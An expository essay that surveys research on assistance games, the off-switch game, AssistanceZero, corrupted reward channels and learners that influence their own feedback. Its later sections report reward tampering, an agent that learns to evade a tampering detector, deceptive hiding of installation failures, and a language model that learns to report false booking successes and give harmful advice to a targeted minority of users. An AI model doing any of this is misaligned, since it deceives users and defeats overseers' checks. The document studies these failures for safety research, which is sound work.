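*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a person who picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and an assistant that can see everything except the goal. They take turns, and on its turn the assistant can help or do nothing. The score is calculated from the person's point of view. Developers don't have to write a rule for every situation, but they must supply models of the task and the person, or a way to learn those models.

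*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) generalized the idea. It started from two flaws in learning a person's reward function and giving it to a robot. First, a robot that adopted the reward function of someone who wants coffee would try to get coffee for itself. Second, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the person acts as if she were alone, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot where the spare filters are.

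In their game, the reward depends on a hidden quantity θ (theta), which describes what the person wants. She knows θ from the start. The robot knows only how likely each value is. At every step both choose an action, see what the other did, and receive the same reward:

reward = R(situation, person's action, robot's action; θ)

The robot gains by learning θ because its score depends on θ, and the person gains by teaching the robot because her score depends on what it does. Nobody has to program the robot to learn or tell the person to teach.

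Teaching can mean choosing an action that looks slightly wrong. Suppose a woman values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She can make two items, and then the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so without the robot she would make two staples. But a robot that sees two staples will infer a strong taste for staples and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint solution, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

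A robot running ordinary IRL would assume that she was making what she liked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users of such systems to break that assumption, and note that wrong assumptions about users are a well-known source of software failures. In the earlier model by Fern and colleagues, the person is a fixed part of the environment and has no reason to teach.

Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best strategy in their restricted version is, in the worst case, as hard as planning with hidden information in general, even when every action has a predictable result. Their worst cases are strange, though, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing until it is too late to help. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, exponentially reduced the computation needed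 for exact solutions and dropped the requirement that the person be perfectly rational. Even so, for years researchers tested assistance games with fewer than 20 possible goals.

### Why an uncertain machine waits

Uncertainty about a reward function often makes no difference to a machine's behaviour. If the machine can't learn anything more, it might as well maximize the average of the reward functions it considers possible. Uncertainty can matter when a person is able to interrupt the machine, because her decision whether to interrupt is new evidence about the reward function.

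*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with three options. It can carry out a plan at once, which is worth an unknown amount U to the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch the robot off.

Say the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that U is 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, and she knows what is good for her, she allows the plan when U is 10 and stops it when U is −10. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot's incentive to wait is

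value of waiting − value of the better alternative = 6 − 2 = 4

The paper proves that if the person is perfectly rational, this incentive is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. The robot doesn't need a separate instinct for obedience, but it does need to treat the person's use of the off switch as information about whether the plan is good. If lightning caused the shutdowns instead, and was as likely to stop a good plan as a bad one, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

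People also sometimes make the wrong decision. If the woman in this example does so with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the plan is good, e must be below 0.05 for waiting to be better. With these symmetrical stakes, the robot should wait only if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

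A machine has less incentive to accept correction as it grows more certain, even if its certainty is unjustified. If it overestimates how reliably people's choices reflect what they want, it will become too confident and stop waiting for correction too early.

### What AssistanceZero adds to AlphaZero

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistance game on a plot of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Each spot holds one of ten kinds of block, counting air. The user can see a plan of the house she is supposed to build, but the assistant can see only the plot and what she does on it. Both gain a point when either of them places or breaks a block correctly, and both lose a point when either does so incorrectly. The team used houses that people had built for an earlier study and held some back for testing. More than 10^400 houses are possible, too many for a program to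 list and rule out one by one.

The team first tried PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy directly through trial and error. The resulting assistant built none of the house, and the simulated user needed 203 actions with it, compared with about 200 alone. With careful tuning, the assistant built 7 per cent of the house and the user needed 191 actions. At the start of training, an assistant that doesn't know the plan mostly gets blocks wrong, so it most easily learns to stop building. The shared score also depends on the user's actions, which makes it hard for the assistant to identify its own contribution.

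(One of the adjustments that helped was to reward the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then profit from stopping the user so that it could do the work itself.)

AssistanceZero separates predicting the house from deciding what to do. It starts from AlphaZero's combination of a network and a search, but AlphaZero knows the rules that decide who wins and can work out its opponent's moves with the same network that chooses its own. A building assistant knows neither which blocks will score nor what the user will do next. The team therefore made three additions to the network:

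- Its input is the history of the session, including the user's actions, and it has a memory to carry that history forward.
- It predicts the finished house, by giving each kind of block a probability at every spot on the plot.
- It predicts the user's next action.

It also keeps AlphaZero's two outputs, a set of probabilities over its own actions and an estimate of future reward. Training reduces a weighted sum of five terms:

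loss = w1 × (gap between the network's action probabilities and the search's)
\+ w2 × (predicted future reward − actual future reward)²
− w3 × log P(true house | history)
\+ w4 × (change from the house it predicted earlier for the same history)
− w5 × log P(user's actual next action | history)

The w1 and w2 terms have counterparts in AlphaZero's loss. The w3 and w5 terms train the network to make the two new predictions. The team added the w4 term because the network tended to focus too heavily on the houses it had seen most recently. Without this term, the assistant's share of the building work fell from 25 to 18 per cent.

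The search then uses both predictions to simulate what might happen:

1. It picks an assistant action to try, in the same way that AlphaZero picks moves to explore.
2. It draws an action for the user from the network's prediction of what she will do next.
3. It applies both actions to the plot, adds them to the history, and estimates the points they would earn.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history it hasn't tried before. There it takes the network's estimate of future reward and uses it to update the value of every assistant action along the way.

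The estimate in step 3 is an average over possible houses:

expected points = sum over all houses of P(house | history) × points if that is the house

To value an action, the assistant needs only the probabilities at the spot it would change, because the network predicts each spot separately and an action changes at most one block. It therefore doesn't have to go through 10^400 houses one at a time, which no computer could do. Suppose the network gives an empty spot a 40 per cent chance of holding wood in the finished house. Placing wood there is worth 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 1 = −0.2 points, so it is better to do nothing. If the user then lays wooden blocks on either side and the probability rises to 80 per cent, the same action is worth 0.6 points.

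Each simulated history includes actions by the user, and the network updates its prediction of the house as they happen. The search can therefore find that giving the user a few turns to place the first corner is worthwhile. The program treats each block the user places as immediate evidence, scoring it with the prediction it makes after seeing that block, because people mostly put blocks where they belong.

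With the same simulated user as in the PPO tests, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and cut the user's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when the team switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions by itself, so the search evidently helped by giving the network better actions to learn from. Without its memory, the assistant contributed nothing.

### Choosing a simulated user

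The assistant needed far more practice than real people could provide, so it trained with a simulated user. If the simulation were poor, the assistant would learn to interpret behavior unlike that of real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated users, most of which they built from just 18 recorded sessions with five people. The person built alone in half the sessions and had help in the other half from an experienced Minecraft player who did not see the plan.

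Two of the eight learned to build by maximizing the reward, with no human data. One used PPO with some randomness added, which approximates the noisy-choice model from earlier sections, and the other used AlphaZero. Three more learned only to imitate the recordings. One of them trained on the solo sessions, one on the assisted sessions, and one on both. The last three used piKL, which starts from an imitator and searches for actions that earn reward while staying close to what the imitator would do.

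The table shows the two reward maximizers and the versions of the other two methods that used all the recordings. The prediction error is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the next action of a real person building alone, so lower is better.

| Simulated user | House finished after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer (PPO) | 79% | 100% | 12.23 |
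| Reward maximizer (AlphaZero) | 82% | 100% | 6.85 |
| Imitator | 9% | 71% | 1.89 |
| Imitator with search (piKL) | 26% | 91% | 1.98 |
| Real people | 25% | 95% | |

The reward maximizers built much faster than people do and predicted people's actions badly. The imitator predicted them best but built too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated until it was in situations that no recording covered. The piKL model was slightly less accurate than the imitator but built at about the same speed as real people, partly because of tuning. It finished 39 per cent of the house in three minutes when tuned to give the search more influence, and 21 per cent when tuned to give it less.

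The team then trained an assistant with each of the eight simulated users and tested each assistant with all of them. Assistants trained with piKL users were the most helpful overall, and those trained with reward maximizers were the least. This is practical evidence against assuming that people are rational, or rational except for random noise, even in a task as simple as copying a plan in blocks. It also suggests that a human model doesn't need much data if the data is combined with a reasonable guess about people's goals. In this game, the researchers knew the goals because they had given people the plans to copy.

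### How much it helped

For the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues used the assistant trained with the piKL user in the table. Working alone, that user finished 90 per cent of the house in 245 actions. With the assistant, the user took 179 actions, and the two finished about 93 per cent. The assistant built about 26 per cent of the house.

They compared it with an assistant trained more like today's language models. It first learned to predict a builder's actions from 10,000 simulated sessions without seeing the plans, and then learned to imitate the human helper in the recordings. This assistant built about 3 per cent of the house and saved the simulated user about four actions. But it had only nine recordings of the helper to imitate, and might have done much better with more. The team didn't test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, because they thought people would struggle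 to judge single actions such as a step to the left.

Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero's assistant and with a human expert, in varying order. They didn't know which helper they had. They rated AssistanceZero's assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained one 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero's assistant than alone. The margins are wide with so few participants (the 90 per cent interval around 3.1 runs from 2.7 to 3.5), but the gap between the two programs is too large to be explained by chance.

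Participants were most impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. In one session it built the walls too high. The user broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant worked out the right height and broke the rest. It treated the broken block like any other user action, with no special rule for corrections, and inferred that a house with lower walls was more probable. The assistant also tended to begin with work that required little knowledge of the plan. For example, after a user marked out the edge of a foundation, it dug out the inside.

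### Inferring a house and learning values

Unlike AlphaZero, AssistanceZero receives evidence about what a person wants and uses what it infers to decide what to do. But its designers supplied three things that would be much harder to supply for human values.

The designers supplied the possible goals. The network can represent any arrangement of ten kinds of block, and it learned which arrangements to expect from the houses in its training data. A user who wanted a bridge would probably have to place a lot of blocks before the assistant stopped predicting a house.

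The researchers had assigned the houses, so they could easily supply the true goal as a label. After every training session, the loss compared the predicted house with the assigned one. Like the robot-arm network, the program learns from labelled examples, which avoids the problem of many goals fitting the same behaviour.

And they supplied the human model, which came from recordings of people who were pursuing assigned houses too.

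The assistant infers which of many houses the user has in mind. The rest of the reward function was fixed before training, and it counts every block equally and counts nothing else. The assistant therefore cannot represent a user's preference for a sunny kitchen over a chimney, or for finishing early with half a roof. In the study, the researchers assigned each participant a house at random and paid participants 20 dollars to take part, so the assistant was inferring an instruction, as the Atari reward models mostly did.

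The definition of an assistance game allows θ to stand, in principle, for everything a person cares about, not only houses. But a developer would have to solve most of the problem of learning human values before training the same program on that version. The training would require a space of possible value systems, a large number of people whose true values were already known, and a simulated person who acts on her values the way real people do.

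Researchers are now extending this approach from Minecraft houses to conversational requests. Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for language models in which messages are the actions and a written description of a task is the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would use the description to judge whether the task got done, so an assistant would earn nothing for merely convincing the simulated user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops a similar conversational game, in which the assistant can ask for clarification and the user can correct it after it acts. The assistant plans with its own model of the user, which the researchers deliberately made different from the simulator they test it with. This makes the test fairer, because no developer will have an exact model of a real user. In both games, the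 hidden goal is still only what someone wants from one conversation.

### Two theorems from July 2026

Two theoretical papers from July 2026 show that some assistance games can be solved efficiently, with guarantees that experiments like the one in Minecraft can't provide. Both solutions require a lot from the person being assisted.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found a class of games in which a person's first informative action reveals her goal completely. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. Shape A needs both new blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. The robot starts 20 per cent confident that she wants A, and she places her block at the side.

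A robot that uses ordinary IRL assumes that she isn't thinking about the robot at all. If she wanted A she would certainly have placed the block at the side, and if she wanted B she would have done so half the time. Its confidence in A rises to

0.2 × 1 ÷ (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

which is still less than a half, so it puts its block on top and completes B. Placing her block on top would have been worse, since that is simply wrong for A. Whenever the robot's initial confidence in A is below one third, a person who wants A can do nothing at this step to get it. It doesn't help if the robot assumes that she is more rational, because a perfectly rational person who wanted B would be just as happy to start at the side.

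The paper's method has the robot assume that the person knows how an IRL robot would interpret her actions. If she wants B, she will place her block on top, which removes all doubt, because a block at the side might mislead the robot. If she wants A, she will place it at the side. Under this assumption, the robot can be certain that a block at the side means A, whatever it believed before.

The proof assumes a known set of goals and a perfectly rational person who chooses her actions as signals and gives up nothing by signalling. The paperclip example fails the last condition, because the woman had to give up 0.02 to make herself clear. The assumption that she is signalling matters even in the block example. If people who want B start at the side half the time without thinking about it, the clever robot will misread them and be wrong in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of games. The IRL robot, which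 always builds B, is wrong in only 20 per cent. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have raised this kind of worry, but reply that their robot at least responds to what the person does, so she can steer it towards either shape. This helps someone who has learned how the robot works, but may not help a first-time user much.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many rounds. In each round, the person has a preference, which may differ from the last one, and takes an action. The assistant sees her action but not her preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward. As they play, they have to develop a code that lets the assistant infer what to do from her actions, which must also be useful in themselves.

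The number of possible codes is enormous, with 10^20 pairs of strategies even when there are only ten preferences and ten actions for each player. The paper gives learning methods that run in a reasonable time and earn, in the long run, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The total shortfall below that level grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. If we ignore logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the number of actions, it grows as T^(3/4), which gives 1,000 units over 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round. If the two players agree on a suitable code beforehand, it grows only as the square root of T, which gives 0.01 per round over the same period. No efficient method can guarantee more than 63 per cent unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false.

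The assistant can use any of a broad family of standard learning algorithms, but the person has to follow a particular one. Before each round she works out a joint plan for both players from all her past preferences, and then plays her half of it. The plan changes rarely enough for the assistant to keep up, but real people don't behave like this. The result also assumes that the lists of preferences and actions are finite, and that the assistant sees the true reward after every round. A Minecraft assistant wouldn't see that reward outside training.

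Finally, the theorem assumes that the sequence of preferences is settled before the first round, so they may change over time but not in response to anything the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that if preferences can depend on earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits to how well any assistant can learn to help. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a user who gets used to the chimneys her assistant keeps adding and begins to ask for them.

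## Learners that can influence the evidence about values

An assistant that keeps adding chimneys until its user asks for them has changed the evidence it learns from. Other systems do this more crudely, by finding a situation in which their reward signal is too high. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent that other researchers trained on a boat-racing game. The agent learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned a high reward even though it lost every race.

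Everitt and colleagues treat this as one case of a wider problem. A house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. A more capable agent might take over the channel that carries its reward and send itself the maximum. A robot in an assistance game might systematically misread what its supervisor does in one particular place. In each case there is a true reward, which is what the designers care about, and an observed reward, which is what the agent receives. A corruption function C links the two:

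observed reward in a state = C(state, true reward in that state)

This is harder to deal with than noise. Random errors average out over many visits, but the boat's reward is too high every time it goes round the lagoon.

### Readings that the learner cannot check

Suppose a world has two states. State A is worth 1, and its reward signal is 1. State B is worth 0, but its reward signal is 10. The learner finds out about a state's reward only by being in that state, so after trying both it has seen a 1 and a 10.

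In a second possible world, B really is worth 10 and the signal is accurate everywhere. The learner would see the same numbers in both worlds, so collecting more of them wouldn't change the odds that it is in one rather than the other, just as AlphaZero couldn't learn about human values by playing more games. Unless the learner already had a reason to distrust B, it will settle there, and in the first world it will earn nothing from then on.

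Everitt and colleagues prove that every learner is in this position if it knows nothing about how its signal might be wrong. Their proof uses mirror images. Put all rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. For any world, there is another in which a state worth r is worth 1 − r instead, and in which the corruption function differs in just the way needed to make the readings come out the same. The learner can't tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. Over t steps, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to t, which means that whatever it gains in one it loses in the other. It follows that

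worst-case loss of any policy ≥ ½ × worst-case loss of the worst policy

where the loss is the shortfall compared with an agent that knows which world it is in. (This is the theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann applied to people's planning, and the mirror image works much like their pair of cancelling minus signs.) A robot that suspects the shower and bakes cakes instead is no better off, since for all it knows the cake reward is the false one.

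Everitt and colleagues also compared two agents in an easier version of the problem, where only a few states have false readings, the agent can go anywhere and stay there, and good states are common. One agent maximizes its observed reward. The other treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, as a value learner is supposed to treat the word "friendly", so it gains nothing from a falsely high reading. More surprisingly, the second agent does just as badly in the worst case. With 100 states that might be corrupt, of which at most two are, either agent can lose an average of 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. The second agent has no way to learn which readings are false, so it favours whichever reading best indicates a good state according to its prior beliefs, and a corrupt state may produce that reading.

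### Hearing about a state from somewhere else

As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which is feedback about a situation or action other than the learner's current situation or latest action. In their formal version, an agent in state s receives the name of some state s′ and a reading of the reward of s′ as it appears from s. The reading may be wrong, but whether it is wrong depends on s, not on s′.

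In the two-state world, the learner might now hear in A that B is worth 0, and hear in B that B is worth 10. If the designers have made sure that the signal in A is reliable, perhaps because A is their own laboratory, the learner can conclude that B is worthless. Without that assurance, it knows only that one of the two readings is wrong. A third state, C, would help if at most one of the three states gives false readings. If the learner also hears in C that B is worth 0, the readings from A and C must be right.

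Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected time if it can travel between all the states and, for each state, at least one of these conditions holds:

- it can hear about that state from a state whose readings are certain to be sound;
- it can hear about that state from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that could be corrupt.

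The second condition guarantees that correct readings win a majority vote. If three states might be corrupt, seven vantage points are enough.

Ordinary reinforcement learning meets neither condition if any reward is corrupt, because an agent can observe a state's reward only from that state. Watching a supervisor is somewhat better, since her actions show which of the nearby states she prefers. But they reveal little about distant states, and Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which a robot misinterprets her behavior in one state, concludes that she likes being there, and never sees evidence to the contrary. Stories work well because they can describe any situation and the robot can hear them almost anywhere. Careful evaluations that a supervisor makes while the robot is back in the lab also work well. Combining several channels is probably safest. People do this when they learn values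 from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from what their parents think of them.

The majority vote works because the errors come from the learner's surroundings. A shower that short-circuits a sensor causes this kind of error, but a prejudice found throughout a culture's stories does not, because a robot would encounter it wherever it went and the few stories without it would be outvoted. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational supervisors and mistaken evaluations need different assumptions.

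Where better feedback isn't available, they suggest that the agent optimize less hard by choosing at random among all the states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest. If at most one state in a thousand is corrupt, and good states are common enough, the average loss is at most about 0.06 per step. The boat would have a fair chance of picking some other way to score well.

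### Asking about actions the learner did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into an algorithm for neural networks. Their agent learns from approval, which is a supervisor's score of how good an action is overall, including its later consequences. At each step, the agent tries to earn as much approval as possible without planning for future approval. It draws two actions from its policy, independently of each other, then performs one, asks the supervisor to score the other, and learns only from that score.

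Suppose an agent can either pick fruit, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which she rates 0. Pressing the button also adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives at the time. An agent that receives ratings only for the action it performs gets 1 for fruit and 10 for the button, so it learns to press the button. Now suppose the agent asks about an action chosen separately from the one it performs, and presses the button half the time. Its ratings then average 1 + 5 = 6 for fruit and 0 + 5 = 5 for the button. Both averages are too high, but pressing the button is equally likely to inflate either action's rating, so fruit stays ahead by 1 and tampering no longer makes the button look better.

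The researchers tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 each. A large apple, behind a door the agent has to unlock, is worth 10 and ends the episode. The world stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor, which the agent can push. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the correct value by more than 10.

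| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, stored out of reach | 6% | 14.8 |
| Reward stored in the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action it performed | 18% | 13.4 |
| Approval of a separate action | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent in the first row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 per cent tampering was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval brought tampering down to the same level. The last two rows used a policy gradient method. With Q-learning, another learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26 to 12 per cent. Much of the improvement came from approval itself, because the agent cared only about its next rating. It didn't seek out the blocks, and tampered only when it came across them on its way to the apples.

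Supervising an agent with a tampering detector is a more obvious remedy, but the agent can learn to evade it. Uesato and colleagues trained their detector on labelled examples, and it caught all the tampering by an agent it hadn't been trained on. But when they trained an agent under the detector's supervision, the agent learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time. It tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

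The decoupled agent's task was easier than a real one in two ways. Its supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, so the supervisor's ratings already accounted for the long-term consequences of each action. The guarantee also assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action. Uesato and colleagues introduce their paper with the example of a personal assistant that alters its user's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. If the assistant makes the user more generous with ratings in general, the assumption holds. If it persuades the user to prefer whatever is easiest to provide, only the ratings for that rise, and asking about a separate action won't correct them. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of corruption don't satisfy the assumption.

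### Steering towards values that are easy to satisfy

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied that second kind of influence in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*. Their learner works out its reward function while already trying to maximize it. They compare it to a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so a child with the banker's goal can expect a reward of 10, and one with the doctor's goal a reward of 1.

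If the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", then asking the mother leads to a reward of 10 and asking the father to a reward of 1. The child therefore asks the mother, and so chooses its own goal. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable because the learner's actions change which reward function it can expect to end up with.

A riggable learner may even give up some reward to get a more favorable answer. Suppose that asking the mother requires a long journey, which takes 0.5 off the final reward in either career. By the banker's standard, asking her is worth 9.5 and asking the father 10. By the doctor's standard, asking her is worth 0.5 and asking the father 1. Going to the mother is therefore worse by both standards, but the child goes anyway, because 9.5 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor.

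An agent can still exploit a learning process that isn't riggable. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide whether it plays White and is rewarded if White wins, or plays Black and is rewarded if Black wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards without swapping the sides. The probability that it will be rewarded for a White win is one half whether or not it swaps, so the process isn't riggable. But if it swaps, it will be rewarded for losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

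The stronger property is to be uninfluenceable. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the learner can discover but not change. This would be true of the child if the parents always agreed. Asking either one would show which of two possible worlds the child lived in, and learning would be ordinary Bayesian updating, as in Dewey's design. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an uninfluenceable process is never riggable. The reverse is also true on average, if the learner considers a wide enough range of possible worlds. They also present a method that uses counterfactuals to make any learning process uninfluenceable.

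Whether the chimney-loving assistant is riggable depends on how its designers defined its goal. If the goal is to build the house the user wanted on the first day, the assistant gains nothing by giving her a taste for chimneys later. If the goal is to build whatever she asks for at the end, the assistant gains by making her easier to please. The first definition looks safer, but under it the assistant would also ignore her if she saw a chimney, thought about it and sensibly changed her mind. The mathematics doesn't determine which influences on a person count as helping her find out what she wants, so somebody has to make that judgment.

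Like the agent that treated its reward signal purely as evidence, an uninfluenceable learner has no motive to corrupt its evidence but can still be wrong.

### When people see only part of the work

A system can also change what people think of it by changing what they see, without altering their values or the channel. Someone who rates an assistant's work often sees only a summary or a log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback in that situation. They assumed that a person forms a belief about what happened from what she can see, then chooses between two pieces of work, with the usual noise, according to how good she believes each one was. Training therefore favours work that looks good to her.

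In the main example, a program has to install two software packages on a user's computer. The first installation always succeeds, and the second succeeds half the time. Installing both packages is worth 11 to the user, and installing only the first is worth 1. If the program tries the second and fails, the outcome is worth −4. The program can also run the second installation with a setting that keeps error messages out of the log. A failure hidden this way is worth −5, because the user would rather know about it.

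The user reads only the log. If the second package doesn't appear in the log, either the program never tried to install it or it tried, failed and hid the failure. If she thinks these are equally likely, she values such a log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure.

| What the program does after the first package | True value | Value as it looks to the user |
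|---|---|---|
| Tries the second and logs any failure | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second and hides any failure | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training on her judgements therefore produces a program that hides its errors. This can happen even if she is suspicious, because with these numbers training rewards hiding errors until she is more than 83 per cent sure that a silent log conceals a failure.

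A more suspicious user creates a different problem. Suppose the second package has only a 10 per cent chance of installing properly, so the program should stop after the first. If the user is 90 per cent sure that silence conceals a failure, she estimates the value of stopping at −4.4, although its true value is 1. She correctly estimates the value of an attempt with full logging at −2.5. The program therefore makes an attempt that will probably fail, losing 3.5 points of real value to avoid appearing to hide a failure.

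Lang and colleagues call the first pattern deceptive inflation. The program makes people overestimate its results by more than the best policy would, which makes it look better. They call the second overjustification. The program reduces how much people underestimate its results, but leaves them worse off by doing so. They compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on what she did last week and leaves no time to discuss what to do next. They prove that if what people see depends only on what happened, and no policy is both among the best-looking and among the truly best, then training will produce at least one of these patterns. "Deceptive" here means only that false beliefs systematically benefit the program, whether or not it intends anything.

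One remedy is to give the learning algorithm a model of what the person could see and how she interprets it. In four small tests where ordinary training chose the wrong policy, this correction led to the right one in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck, because the feedback in that test did not fully determine what the user valued. In the installation example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the program switched off error messages. Feedback on logs therefore can't show how she would value each case, and a learner could wrongly conclude that she loves successful installations with error messages switched off. When the feedback does determine her values, a small error in the model of her beliefs causes only a small error in the result. But someone has to supply that model, and people's beliefs about a computer they can't see into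 vary widely.

A system with the right values might still hide information, at least in theory. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that has exactly the same goals as the person it helps. They found three reasons why it might choose an action that gives her less information, even when another action would give her more and otherwise have the same effects.

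An assistant may know something that the person doesn't and have no direct way to tell her. It can then signal what it knows by hiding part of what she sees. But if we judge the assistant's whole policy instead of its individual actions, there is always a best solution that doesn't interfere with what she sees.

An AI assistant may also hide information from a person to find out what she wants. For example, an assistant might be about to plan a woman's drives for the next month without knowing whether she cares more about scenery or speed. The coast road is prettier and, because of an accident on the motorway, it is also faster this morning. If she sees the traffic report, she will take the coast road whichever she values more. If the assistant withholds the report, she will assume that the motorway is faster as usual, and her choice will reveal her preference. Learning this might be worth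 one slow morning, but Emmons and colleagues prove that this reason for hiding information disappears if she can tell the assistant what she likes.

The last reason depends on human error. Suppose one of two options is better than the other by either 2 or 6, with equal probability, and a woman chooses according to the noisy-choice model with b = 1. If she doesn't know the size of the gap, she acts on the average of 4 and picks the better option about 98 per cent of the time. If the assistant tells her the size, she picks the better option 88 per cent of the time when the gap is 2 and almost always when it is 6, or about 94 per cent on average. An assistant that relies on this model will therefore withhold the size of the gap to help her choose well. I think this is a reason to distrust the model, since few people who learned that the better option was ahead by only 2 would be glad that an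 assistant had kept it from them.

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can account for the interference and still hold well-calibrated beliefs. Actual users, however, don't know the policies of the systems they use.

### Training language models on users' ratings

All of these problems arise together when a developer trains a language model on its users' ratings. The user rates an answer she has just read, so her feedback isn't decoupled from it. The answer may have changed her mind, and she may not know everything the system did. Developers have an incentive to train this way because the ratings are free and they have commercial reasons to want satisfied users.

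Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what such training does. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained model from Meta, and put it in four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 openings in total. Users talked about their problems as if to a therapist, asked for help with a booking, asked whether they should try something harmful such as smoking, or asked about politics. Other language models played the users and supplied their ratings. After each round, the team trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, using a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for a single answer, and then ran the next round with the updated model.

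Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, and users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage violence, theft and drug use in users who wanted encouragement. In the political conversations, it learned to agree with any opinion, however extreme. Google's Gemma 2 models, of up to 27 billion parameters, produced similar results.

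In the first experiment every user gave ratings that rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so a second experiment repeated the therapy conversations with a mixed population. Most users were independent-minded and rated good advice highly. A minority depended too much on the chatbot and gave high ratings when it approved of what they wanted to do. Even when this minority was only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to recognize them from the background information it had about them, and gave them harmful advice while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. The reward favours this behaviour because each group gives its best ratings to a different kind of answer. This targeting also makes the harm hard to find. The model trained with the 2 per cent minority scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

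The first of the team's two main remedies was to mix ordinary safety examples into each round. Even when these made up 75 per cent of the training data, the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations hardly fell, although the model did better on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

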